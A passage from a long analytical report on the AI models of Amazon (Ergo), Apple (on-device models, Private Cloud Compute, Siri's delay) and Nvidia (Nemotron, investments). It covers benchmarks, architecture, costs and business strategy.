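Amazon also wound down much of Nova. AWS had classified Canvas as a legacy model on 30 March, according to its *Model lifecycle*, and set September end-of-life dates for Canvas, Reel and Premier. Staff said these models and Omni were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning Amazon maintained them but put little into improving them. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon kept Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act, and moved resources to Abbeel's team for a single new frontier model.

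Amazon was already building Ergo when it closed its AGI Lab, having started on the "production line" behind the model around January. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* took the closure as a sign that Amazon had stopped trying to build the cleverest model, which was a fair reading of the layoffs but missed the work on Ergo. DeSantis had explained why a change was needed the month before the cuts, when he told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing*.

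Amazon could not have expected the results of its two hiring deals. Adept's team, hired to build agents, left after producing one product, while a robotics researcher from Covariant ended up running Amazon's most important model project.

### What Ergo is and what it costs

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model for coding and other long tasks, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. It can take in a million tokens and write up to 128,000, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). Anyone can download Ergo's weights, unlike Nova's, which were private.

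At the launch, DeSantis explained the change of policy by saying that customers increasingly want open weights for control over their AI, but most companies that make capable open-weight models are in China, which raises worries about supply, security and future regulation. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) gives the fullest account of his explanation. As some evidence of the demand, Millward cites figures from the software company Databricks, where open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through one of its services rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

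The licence is free and lets users run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo, and build it into commercial products, if they follow an acceptable use policy. The main restriction is on companies that offer Ergo itself as a service. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that such a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Microsoft and Google therefore can't sell access to Ergo on their clouds without Amazon's consent.

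Users who run Ergo themselves are also responsible for its safeguards. Amazon released the weights without the training data, so a company that fine-tunes Ergo faces the forgetting problem that Forge was meant to solve.

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens, 60% less than Nova Premier did, and $3 per million output tokens, 76% less. It is also a much better model than Nova Premier.

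### Speed on Amazon's chips

Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 chips. A "turbo" mode reaches 2,200, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). Amazon offers turbo only as a limited preview and has not announced a price for it. At these speeds, an answer of the maximum length would take a little over five minutes in the normal mode and about one minute in turbo.

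Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. The chips have to read all the active parameters to produce each token. At one byte per parameter that is 55 gigabytes, so 400 tokens a second requires reading 22 terabytes a second. A Trainium3 chip can read 4.9 terabytes a second, so at least five chips have to share the work. Turbo mode would need 121 terabytes a second, or 25 chips, unless software that predicts several tokens ahead reduces the number of reads.

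Amazon's answer is a system called Trainium3SR. Trainium3 processes the user's input, many tokens at a time, and a second chip generates the output one token after another. The second chip uses SRAM, memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster than ordinary memory but holds far less.

Customers who download Ergo may not get the same speeds, because Amazon tuned it for its own hardware. The weights work with vLLM and SGLang, the most popular programs for running open models, but TechCrunch found it unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

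### Reading the results table

Amazon published Ergo's scores on twelve tests beside those of twelve other models. The table shows eleven of the tests and four of the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest open competitor. Scores with an asterisk come from independent leaderboards, and the rest come from tests Amazon ran.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
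|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Code Quality (private) | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9* | 65.5* |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2* | 58.3 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | 63.5* | 54.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
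| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0* | 73.3* | 76.4* | 68.5* |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 87.5 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (a rating, not a percentage) | 1615* | 1672* | 1783* | 1570* |

Ergo scored less than half as much as Fable 5.2 or Astra on FrontierSWE v2 and ProgramBench, the two public coding tests that separate the generations most clearly. On DeepSWE, it finished within a point of Fable 5.2 and ahead of Astra, but this is weak evidence that Ergo is a frontier model because DeepSWE separates strong models poorly. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 69.2 on DeepSWE, only two points below Astra, yet trailed Astra by more than 25 points on AI SWE and by 56 on FrontierSWE v2.

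The gap is widest on very long tasks, where Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time and Fable 5.2 72.6%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If each task had 20 stages and a single failure ruined it, these scores would correspond to success rates of 92.4% and 98.4% per stage, so Ergo would fail about five times as often at each stage. DeSantis's claim at the launch that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close holds for shorter tasks but is much too generous for long ones.

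DeSantis's other claim, that Ergo is ahead of the best models from a few months earlier, is better supported. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on eleven.

Amazon also says, correctly, that Ergo ranks first or second among open models on all seven coding tests it reports. The ranking leaves out GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Ergo came sixth of eight open models.

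Only two of Ergo's scores, on AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, come from outside Amazon. Ergo ranked second among open models on both and ahead of Astra, so Amazon's claim that it is a competitive open model has some outside support.

### What the private tests can prove

The tasks in Amazon's three private tests range from retail to chip design. Amazon kept the test data out of training, so these tests are less prone than public ones to the contamination that critics suspected in Microsoft's Phi models.

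But outsiders can't inspect the tasks, the instructions or the grading, so they can't tell whether some tasks are ambiguous or whether the software around the models suited Ergo better than its competitors. A team can also keep test data out of training but still try several versions of a model and pick the one that scores best. Ergo may have learned from other Amazon code written in the same style with the same tools, which would help it even if it had never seen the tasks.

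Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have tuned Kimi to the public tests, in which case the private ones are the better guide to which model is stronger, or the private tests may favour Amazon's own model. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which. Ergo's losses to the closed models are more believable because they go against Amazon's interest.

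Anyone with enough hardware can rerun the public tests on Ergo, since the weights are available. Amazon could partly open the private tests to similar checking by letting an independent tester run them in confidence.

Amazon also bases its cost claims on the private tests. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Amazon says Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost, so Opus 5.5 cost roughly $14 per task. Dividing these costs by the success rates gives about $2.20 for each task Ergo solved and $16.50 for each one Opus 5.5 solved.

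A customer can use both models, running Ergo on every task first and then Opus 5.5 on the 34.6% that Ergo fails. The average cost per task is then about $6.30, less than half the cost of using Opus 5.5 for everything. The combination should solve at least as many tasks as Opus 5.5 alone, provided the customer has tests that reliably catch Ergo's failures. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip business, told TechCrunch that the company's engineers like Claude in some cases and use Ergo when time and cost per task matter most.

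## Apple's models, its private cloud and the delayed Siri

Amazon designed Ergo for servers full of AI chips, but Apple wanted to handle most requests on the phone, where a model shares memory and battery with everything else. In June 2024 Apple announced a small model for devices and a larger one for servers as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, summarizing and image features. It also announced a much more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant. The first writing tools arrived that autumn, but the new Siri took more than two years.

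### A small model with swappable parts

The on-device model has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's 2024 technical report gives the first version's size as 2.58 billion, plus 0.15 billion for the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Apple pruned a 6.4-billion-parameter model to make it, then trained the result mainly to match a larger model's predictions. This distillation raised its scores by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and about 3% on school arithmetic.

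A model this small is not very good at strict jobs such as writing notification summaries in a fixed style. Apple therefore trains adapters for individual features. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that plugs into the model's layers. A full table of 3,072 by 3,072 has 9.4 million parameters. Its adapter consists of two narrow tables, 3,072 by 16 and 16 by 3,072, with about 98,000 parameters in total, or 1% as many. A whole adapter takes up tens of megabytes. The phone loads the adapter it needs and leaves the main model unchanged, so one model can serve dozens of features.

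The summary adapter also had to correct the device model's tendency to answer questions or follow instructions in an email instead of summarizing the email. The server model didn't do this, so Apple had it summarize many such emails and trained the adapter on the results.

### Fitting the model into a phone

The first iPhones to run Apple Intelligence had 8 gigabytes of memory for everything. A model's parameters need this much:

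**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

| Version | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 5.5 GB |
| As released in 2024 | 3.7 on average | 1.3 GB |
| With the 2025 method | 2, but 4 for the embedding table | 0.7 GB |

All three rows use the 2024 parameter count, because Apple gave only a rounded figure for 2025.

With 2 bits, a parameter can have only four values. Rounding a finished model that coarsely would do a lot of damage, so Apple simulates the rounding during training, as Apple (2025) explains in its second technical report:

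**W′ = s × (clamp(round(W/s + z)) − z)**

W is the original parameter, W′ is the rounded one, s sets the spacing between the allowed values, and z shifts them. The clamp function replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. Apple chose the values −1.5s, −0.5s, 0.5s and 1.5s. If s is 0.02, a parameter of 0.013 becomes 0.01, and one of 0.05 becomes 0.03, the largest allowed value. Training then adjusts both the spacing and the parameters to reduce the loss of quality from rounding. Afterwards, Apple trains an adapter to recover some of the lost quality.

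Compressing the device model to an eighth of its size lowered its MMLU score from 67.8% to 64.4% and its score on an instruction-following test from 85.1% to 82.3%, which are small losses for that much compression. But Apple's main comparison with competitors uses the uncompressed model, which beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B by only 1.5 points on MMLU. The compressed version used on phones scored 2 points below the uncompressed Qwen, although Qwen would presumably lose something from compression too.

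The model also needs working memory. For every token it has read or written, each layer stores numbers called keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them. With the 2024 model's dimensions, this cache holds 53,248 numbers per token, or 218 megabytes for 4,096 tokens at one byte per number. In 2025 Apple had the last 37.5% of the layers reuse the cache from earlier ones, which would reduce that to 136 megabytes. Those layers also have no keys and values to compute while the model reads a prompt, so the answer starts about 37.5% sooner.

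### The server model

A large model usually runs on several chips, which have to exchange results about twice per layer. Apple divided its 2025 server model into parallel tracks, smaller models that each run a block of layers before exchanging results. With 48 layers in blocks of four, the chips would synchronize 12 times instead of 96. The model is also a mixture of experts, and each track has its own experts. Three of every four attention layers cover only the previous 4,096 tokens, which keeps the cache small.

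Apple compressed the model into a format that its chips could already unpack, using circuits built for images in games. Each 128-bit block holds 36 parameters, or 3.56 bits per parameter. Every block also needs a separate 16-bit number, which brings the total to 4 bits per parameter. Compression lowered the model's MMLU score slightly, from 80.0% to 79.2%.

The server model scored well below its competitors on MMLU even before compression. In Apple's comparison, it scored 80.2%, against 84.9% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which Apple describes as similar in size, and 85.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old. Human graders rated Apple's model favourably against Scout, but not against GPT-4o.

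In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues tested the model independently by altering the software on their own Macs to send it exam questions. The model scored noticeably below Apple's figures on MMLU when the prompt contained five worked examples, but between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures when it was allowed to reason step by step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was at least 16.7% ahead.

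### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute, handled some ordinary tasks. Dittmar and colleagues found that in macOS 15.4, proofreading ran on the Mac, but summarizing an email or a selected passage required a server. The software didn't show users where a task was running, and it had no setting to keep everything on the device.

A request goes through these steps, which Apple set out in 2024 in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*:

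1. The device gets a batch of single-use tokens in advance. Apple checks that the device is eligible and signs the tokens "blind", without seeing them, so it can later tell that a token is genuine but not whose it is.
2. When a task is too hard for the local model, the device asks for servers and receives a small group to choose from. Each has a certificate for its hardware and a cryptographic fingerprint of its software.
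3. The device looks for the fingerprint in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but cannot remove them without detection. If the fingerprint isn't there, the device sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the chosen servers can read it, and sends it through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the device's internet address but not the request.
5. A gateway checks the token. One server then decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
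6. The server deletes the request. It also changes its disk encryption keys at every restart, so anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

The server has to decrypt the request because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for large language models. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes this as a limitation but calls the overall design exceptional.

Apple set five requirements for the system:

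- **Stateless computation:** the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself enforces the protections, without relying on outside components or on staff following a policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system.
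- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it.

Apple publishes the software for every production server, some of its source code, and tools that let researchers run it on a Mac. That is far more than other AI companies offered when the system launched. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers can't compile the source into an identical program, so they have to analyse the finished program, which is slow. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a new version after logging it. During that time, devices may send data to software that no outsider has examined. The log would preserve evidence of a malicious version, which is a strong deterrent, but it wouldn't stop devices from sending the first requests to that version.

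Users also have to trust that Apple's chips have no hidden weakness, that nobody tampered with the servers before installation, and that the relay company doesn't share internet addresses with Apple.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the live system with altered tokens and found it less strict than Apple's documents describe. A "single-use" token worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted tokens from a different device and skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code. The researchers also found a value that could link requests from the same device, though only the server processing a request receives everything needed to link them. None of these faults exposed what a user had written. The skipped check is still worrying because it shows that reading the published code is not enough to know what the servers do.

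### How Apple missed its date

In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could draw on a person's messages and email, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. When asked what time someone's mother would land, it found her flight and checked its status. Apple promoted these abilities in advertisements for the iPhone 16. On 7 March 2025, the company said they would take longer than expected and arrive "in the coming year".

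Bloomberg reported that the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. A request with three steps that each work 90% of the time would succeed 73% of the time, which is within that range.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, later said that the first version combined Siri's old command system with a language model and could not reach the quality Apple wanted. Apple switched to a new design in spring 2025. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri around then, told reporters that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

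Other reports blamed management. The Information described indecision in the AI group and friction with Federighi's software group. The New York Times reported that Apple's finance chief had cut back a planned increase in the budget for AI chips. Both accounts relied mostly on unnamed insiders, but Apple's reorganization fits them fairly well. In March 2025 Apple moved Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's models, left for Meta that July. In December Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire and hired Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, to lead its AI work under Federighi.

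Customers sued Apple for false advertising within two weeks of the postponement, arguing that they had bought phones for features that didn't exist. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, then found that Apple's "available now" label wrongly implied that the new Siri was already out. Apple disputed the finding but agreed to follow the division's recommendations. In June, shareholders sued too, alleging that Apple had misled them about its progress. The customers had a good case that the advertisements were misleading, but it was probably harder to show how much of a phone's price was for Siri.

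### The agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Apple said in the joint statement that it had evaluated its options and found Google's technology "the most capable foundation" (Google, 2026). The models would still run only on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. AppleInsider reports that Google confirmed it would not receive Apple users' data.

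Daring Fireball (2026) notes that Apple declined to comment on the terms. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. That is much less than the $20 billion Google paid Apple in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

The agreement led to five models, which Apple announced in June 2026:

| Model | Where it runs | Main job |
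|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | Device | General text features |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active) | Apple's most capable devices | Voices, dictation, images |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Agents and difficult reasoning |

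Core Advanced has the most original design of them. Even at 2 bits per parameter it would fill 5 gigabytes, so Apple keeps the whole model in the phone's flash storage and copies only the experts it needs into memory. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model can choose different experts for every token. If each choice meant reading 2 billion parameters, or half a gigabyte, from storage that delivers 2 gigabytes a second, the model could produce only four tokens a second. Core Advanced instead chooses its experts once for the prompt and changes them only occasionally while generating the response.

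In January Apple and Google said Apple's models would be "based on" Gemini, while in June Apple wrote of a collaboration and emphasised its own research. AFM 3 Cloud keeps the parallel tracks from Apple's 2025 design, and Core Advanced uses a method that Apple's researchers developed, so neither is simply a renamed copy of Gemini. Google probably contributed mostly training data and methods to these two. Apple has disclosed much less about the design of Cloud Pro, its most capable model, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to Gemini. Apple also builds the server software, the adapters for some image features and the connections to apps.

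Cloud Pro is the first Apple model to run in another company's data centres. Apple applies the same five requirements there, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. It still approves all the software. For parts that could leak user data, it requires proof of integrity from chips made by at least two independent suppliers. Not all the protections were in place when the preview began in June, and Apple planned to add the rest over the summer.

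In Apple's tests, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the older model on 8.7%. The gain was smaller for the on-device model, Core, which graders preferred on 45.6% of prompts, against 23.3% for its predecessor. Because Apple's June results compare the models only with their predecessors, they are good evidence that the models improved a lot, but not that Apple caught up with other developers. Apple's 2025 report had included comparisons with GPT-4o and several open models.

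### Siri AI reaches users

Apple released the rebuilt assistant, now called Siri AI, with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). Mendes's *Siri AI launches in English this month* (2026) reports that the assistant launched in English and that Apple scheduled five more languages for October. Pritchard's *Gemini-Powered Siri* (2026) reports that the launch excluded the EU.

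By November, developers testing iOS 27.3 could use Siri to carry out some tasks in apps. Siri will not get wider control of Apple's own apps before spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026). John Ternus, who succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive, is reportedly pressing engineers to make Siri work as an agent, possibly as early as next year (Chawake, *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, 2026).

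### Did privacy hold Apple back?

Apple's privacy rules made its AI features harder to develop. Companies that keep users' conversations can see where an assistant fails and train it on those cases, while Apple promises not to keep requests or train on private data. The lack of real examples matters especially for a feature that searches people's own messages, because test inboxes are much tidier than real ones. Apple also had to build a new kind of server before it could run a large model, and at first that system worked only with Apple's own chips.

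But the Siri that Apple released in 2026 runs under the same five requirements as the system it announced in 2024, so those requirements did not rule out a much better assistant. They also explain little of the server model's weakness. Compression lowered its MMLU score by 0.8 points, but it was already 5.5 points behind GPT-4o before compression.

Apple could have trained on more public text without breaking any privacy promise. It pre-trained its 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. If Apple's model had the same 17 billion active parameters as Scout, its pre-training took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of what Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1. Apple could afford more, so it seems to have chosen not to spend more on training.

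Privacy requirements probably delayed Apple's use of larger outside models. Apple says that before 2026 nobody had combined the necessary protections on other companies' hardware at this scale. It had a partial workaround from December 2024, when Siri became able to pass questions to ChatGPT with the user's permission.

Management and engineering explain more of the delay. Apple chose a design that it later had to abandon, and advertised features before they worked reliably. Its release schedule is still a problem. *Apple's AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* (Chawake, 2026) raises the concern that Apple updates Siri too slowly to keep up with competing agents. Apple can change its server models at any time, but new Siri abilities that depend on the phone's software have to wait for the next version of iOS.

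## Nvidia and IBM, which give models away to sell other products

Unlike Apple, which keeps its models on devices and servers it controls, Nvidia and IBM let anyone download theirs, including competitors. They do this because they make their money from products that customers buy to use with a model.

### When a free model pays

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Every language model runs on chips, so a good free model gives more companies a reason to buy or rent chips from Nvidia. IBM's complements are software for running and monitoring models and consulting services to install it.

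Giving a model away is more profitable than charging for it when:

**s × m × ΔS > R + L**

ΔS is the extra spending on the complement that results from making the model free, s is the share of that spending that goes to the company, and m is its profit margin. R is what the company could have earned by selling the model. L is the profit it loses if the free model takes business from its own customers.

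Nvidia's model programme would need to raise chip sales only slightly to cover its cost. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 93% of its total. Suppose the programme costs $500 million a year and Nvidia keeps 75 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit. An increase of less than 0.2% in data centre sales would then cover the cost.

The formula also shows when a company should stop giving its models away. If a free model runs just as well on other companies' chips, s falls. If the model becomes one of the best in the world, R rises, because people would pay a lot for it. For Nvidia, L would rise too, because OpenAI and Anthropic buy its chips and a free model as good as theirs would cut their income. Giving models away therefore costs a company least when its models are good but behind the frontier, as Nvidia's and IBM's are. Dangerous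 capabilities are a separate reason not to publish weights.

24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) describes Nvidia's free package of models, chemistry data and training instructions as a loss leader for hardware. Argonne National Laboratory in the US and Japan's RIKEN institute are using the package to build research agents.

### Splitting a layer across chips

Nvidia's early contribution to large models was a training method. *Megatron-LM* (2019) showed how to split the work of a single layer across several chips, and Microsoft and Nvidia later used this method within each server to train Megatron-Turing NLG.

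In one half of a layer, the chips multiply the incoming data X by a table of parameters A, apply a function f that turns most negative numbers into roughly zero, and multiply the result by a second table B. With two chips, the calculation goes like this:

1. Both chips receive X. One holds the left half of A's columns and the other holds the right half, so each can work out its half of the result and apply f.
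2. Each chip multiplies its half by the matching rows of B.
3. The chips exchange their results and add them.

**Z = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂**

Splitting A by rows would be worse, because each chip would have only part of every sum. If one chip had 3 and the other −5, the true total would be −2, which f turns into about 0. Applying f to each part separately would give 3 + 0 = 3. So the chips would have to exchange results before applying f as well as at the end.

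The other half of the layer is attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Attention consists of many independent units called heads, so each chip can compute different heads. For each layer, the chips exchange data twice when the model makes a prediction and twice more when they calculate the adjustments during training.

The Megatron team trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. Each GPU ran at 76% of the speed that a single GPU reached when training a smaller model alone. The GPUs exchange data so often that they need very fast connections, which Nvidia also sells.

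### Nemotron-4 and its synthetic data

In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a base model, a version that follows instructions and a reward model, which grades answers. The licence let companies train other models on Nemotron's output, whereas OpenAI's terms restricted such use of its own models' output. This suited Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies need to train models.

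More than 98% of the data that Nvidia used for post-training was synthetic. People supplied only about 20,000 examples, half of them to train the reward model. The main steps were:

1. A model wrote prompts on a long list of topics, with varied tasks and formats.
2. It wrote several answers to each prompt. For conversations, it played both the user and the assistant.
3. The reward model graded the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and the team dropped the poor ones.
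4. The team made pairs of better and worse answers. Where a problem had a known solution, that decided which was better. Otherwise the reward model usually did.
5. Training on the pairs made the better answers more likely.

Mixtral, a smaller open model from the French company Mistral, wrote the first round of answers. After training on them, Nemotron was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to write the next round. Nemotron could surpass Mixtral because it had already learned far more in pre-training, on 9 trillion tokens, than Mixtral's answers could teach it. It mainly needed to learn how to use that knowledge in a conversation.

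On a set of difficult comparisons, the reward model picked the answer that people had marked as better 87% of the time, while a general chatbot did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Replacing most of the attention layers

A model made entirely of attention layers slows down on long texts because its cache of keys and values keeps growing and the chips have to read all of it for each new token.

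Nvidia replaced most of these layers in Nemotron 3, the family it introduced in December 2025. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models that mostly alternate mixture-of-experts layers with Mamba-2 layers, a type of state-space layer. Instead of a cache, a state-space layer keeps a fixed set of numbers, called the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form:

**hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜ × xₜ**

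Here h is the state, x is the new token's data, and the layer calculates a and b from the token. When a is close to 1, the layer keeps most of its previous state. If a stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 0.5% of its original size after 50 more tokens. Because a changes with the text, the layer can learn to keep a name and discard filler.

A fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long document, so Nemotron 3 keeps a few attention layers, which can look up an exact phrase from much earlier in the text.

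Using attention in only some layers can save a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 30 layers that carry information between tokens, and each would store 512 numbers per token if it used attention. At one byte per number, the cache for a million tokens would take 15.4 gigabytes. If only six of the layers used attention, the cache would take 3.1 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the other layers' states.

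The largest version, Ultra, followed in June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Microsoft used for MAI-Base-1. Nvidia reports that Ultra is about as accurate as other leading open models and generates output five times as fast.

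### Nemotron 3.5 and what Nvidia publishes

Nvidia's newest general language models in December 2026 were Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion parameters and 12 billion active, and Lightning, with 30 billion and 3 billion active. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia distilled them from its own larger models. For each token, Nvidia trained the smaller model to match the probabilities the larger one gave to the 128 tokens it rated most likely. These probabilities teach the smaller model more than the correct token alone would, because they also show which other tokens would have been nearly as good.

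Once Ultra existed, distilling it into Super took less than 3% of the compute used to pre-train Ultra. Training Super on a trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²² operations, and computing Ultra's predictions took another 1.1 × 10²³.

Super scored 51.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, better than Ultra and only a point below Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which has almost three times as many active parameters. Super did much worse on DeepSWE, scoring 24.6%, or 34.5% when several copies worked in parallel and checked the results. Amazon reported DeepSWE scores of 74.2% for Ergo and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences in test software may explain part of the gap, but probably not 40 points. Super is efficient for its size but well behind the best open models on harder coding work.

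Nvidia publishes more than most developers. Besides the weights, it released training datasets and recipes, which Amazon did not release for Ergo. The recipes also document mistakes made in training. A stage of coding practice on texts of up to 256,000 tokens damaged Super's handling of longer texts, cutting its score on a million-token test to 33.5. Nvidia needed another 9 billion tokens of training to bring the score back to 81.0. According to Nvidia's model page, Lightning's licence, OpenMDW 1.1, is permissive and was written to cover data and documents as well as weights.

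Nvidia's Indian-language data is good evidence that its openness is meant to help sell chips. Nvidia used Google's Gemma and a translation model to produce 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 languages, then trained Super on about 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it written by people. Super's scores rose by 5 to 10 points on five tests. Nvidia made at least 280 times as much text as it used, and says it will publish the whole collection for other developers. Many of those who train on it will use Nvidia's chips.

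The models also run especially well on those chips. Nvidia offers Super in NVFP4, a format with about 4 bits per parameter that its recent processors handle directly. In Nvidia's test, this version produced 2.43 times as much text per GPU as the 16-bit one, with almost no loss of accuracy. Anyone can run Super on another company's hardware but may not get that speed.

The next family is due in early 2027, starting with Nemotron 4 Super, which Nvidia previewed on 1 December 2026.

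Nvidia also wants to own Hugging Face, the main place where developers find open models, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would support every developer's models and would not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Huang's promise would limit the more obvious abuses, but small advantages for Nvidia, such as search results that favour models tuned for its chips, would be harder to detect.

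### Investing in its own customers

Nvidia also raises demand for chips by funding the companies that buy them. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Its holdings include OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, it had promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

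In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Nvidia then also supported OpenAI's plan to lease a huge data centre in Ohio. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, but lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit if Nvidia guarantees the payments. The companies first discussed a guarantee of $250 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5% when the news came out, and it cut the proposal to under $120 billion because investors were concerned about the risk (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) puts the final amount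 at up to $105 billion.

A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing as long as OpenAI pays. If there were a 10% chance of default, and Nvidia would then lose half the guaranteed amount, the expected cost would be about $5 billion. But OpenAI would be most likely to default in a general AI slump, when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too. James Kisner, an analyst whom Osmonbekov quotes, makes the same point about Nvidia's shareholdings, calling the company "double exposed".

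Kisner also says that a cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. The share purchases can explain only part of its sales. Nvidia's revenue was $57 billion in the October 2025 quarter and $115.8 billion a year later. If revenue was at least $57 billion in each of the two quarters before the latest one, the purchases came to at most 25% of revenue over the nine months. Some of the money Nvidia invested went to companies that don't buy chips in bulk. The guarantees are a bigger concern, because they let customers borrow far more than Nvidia invests.

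*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Kisner expects Kress to continue the investments, but a little more cautiously.

### From a quiz show to a cancer hospital

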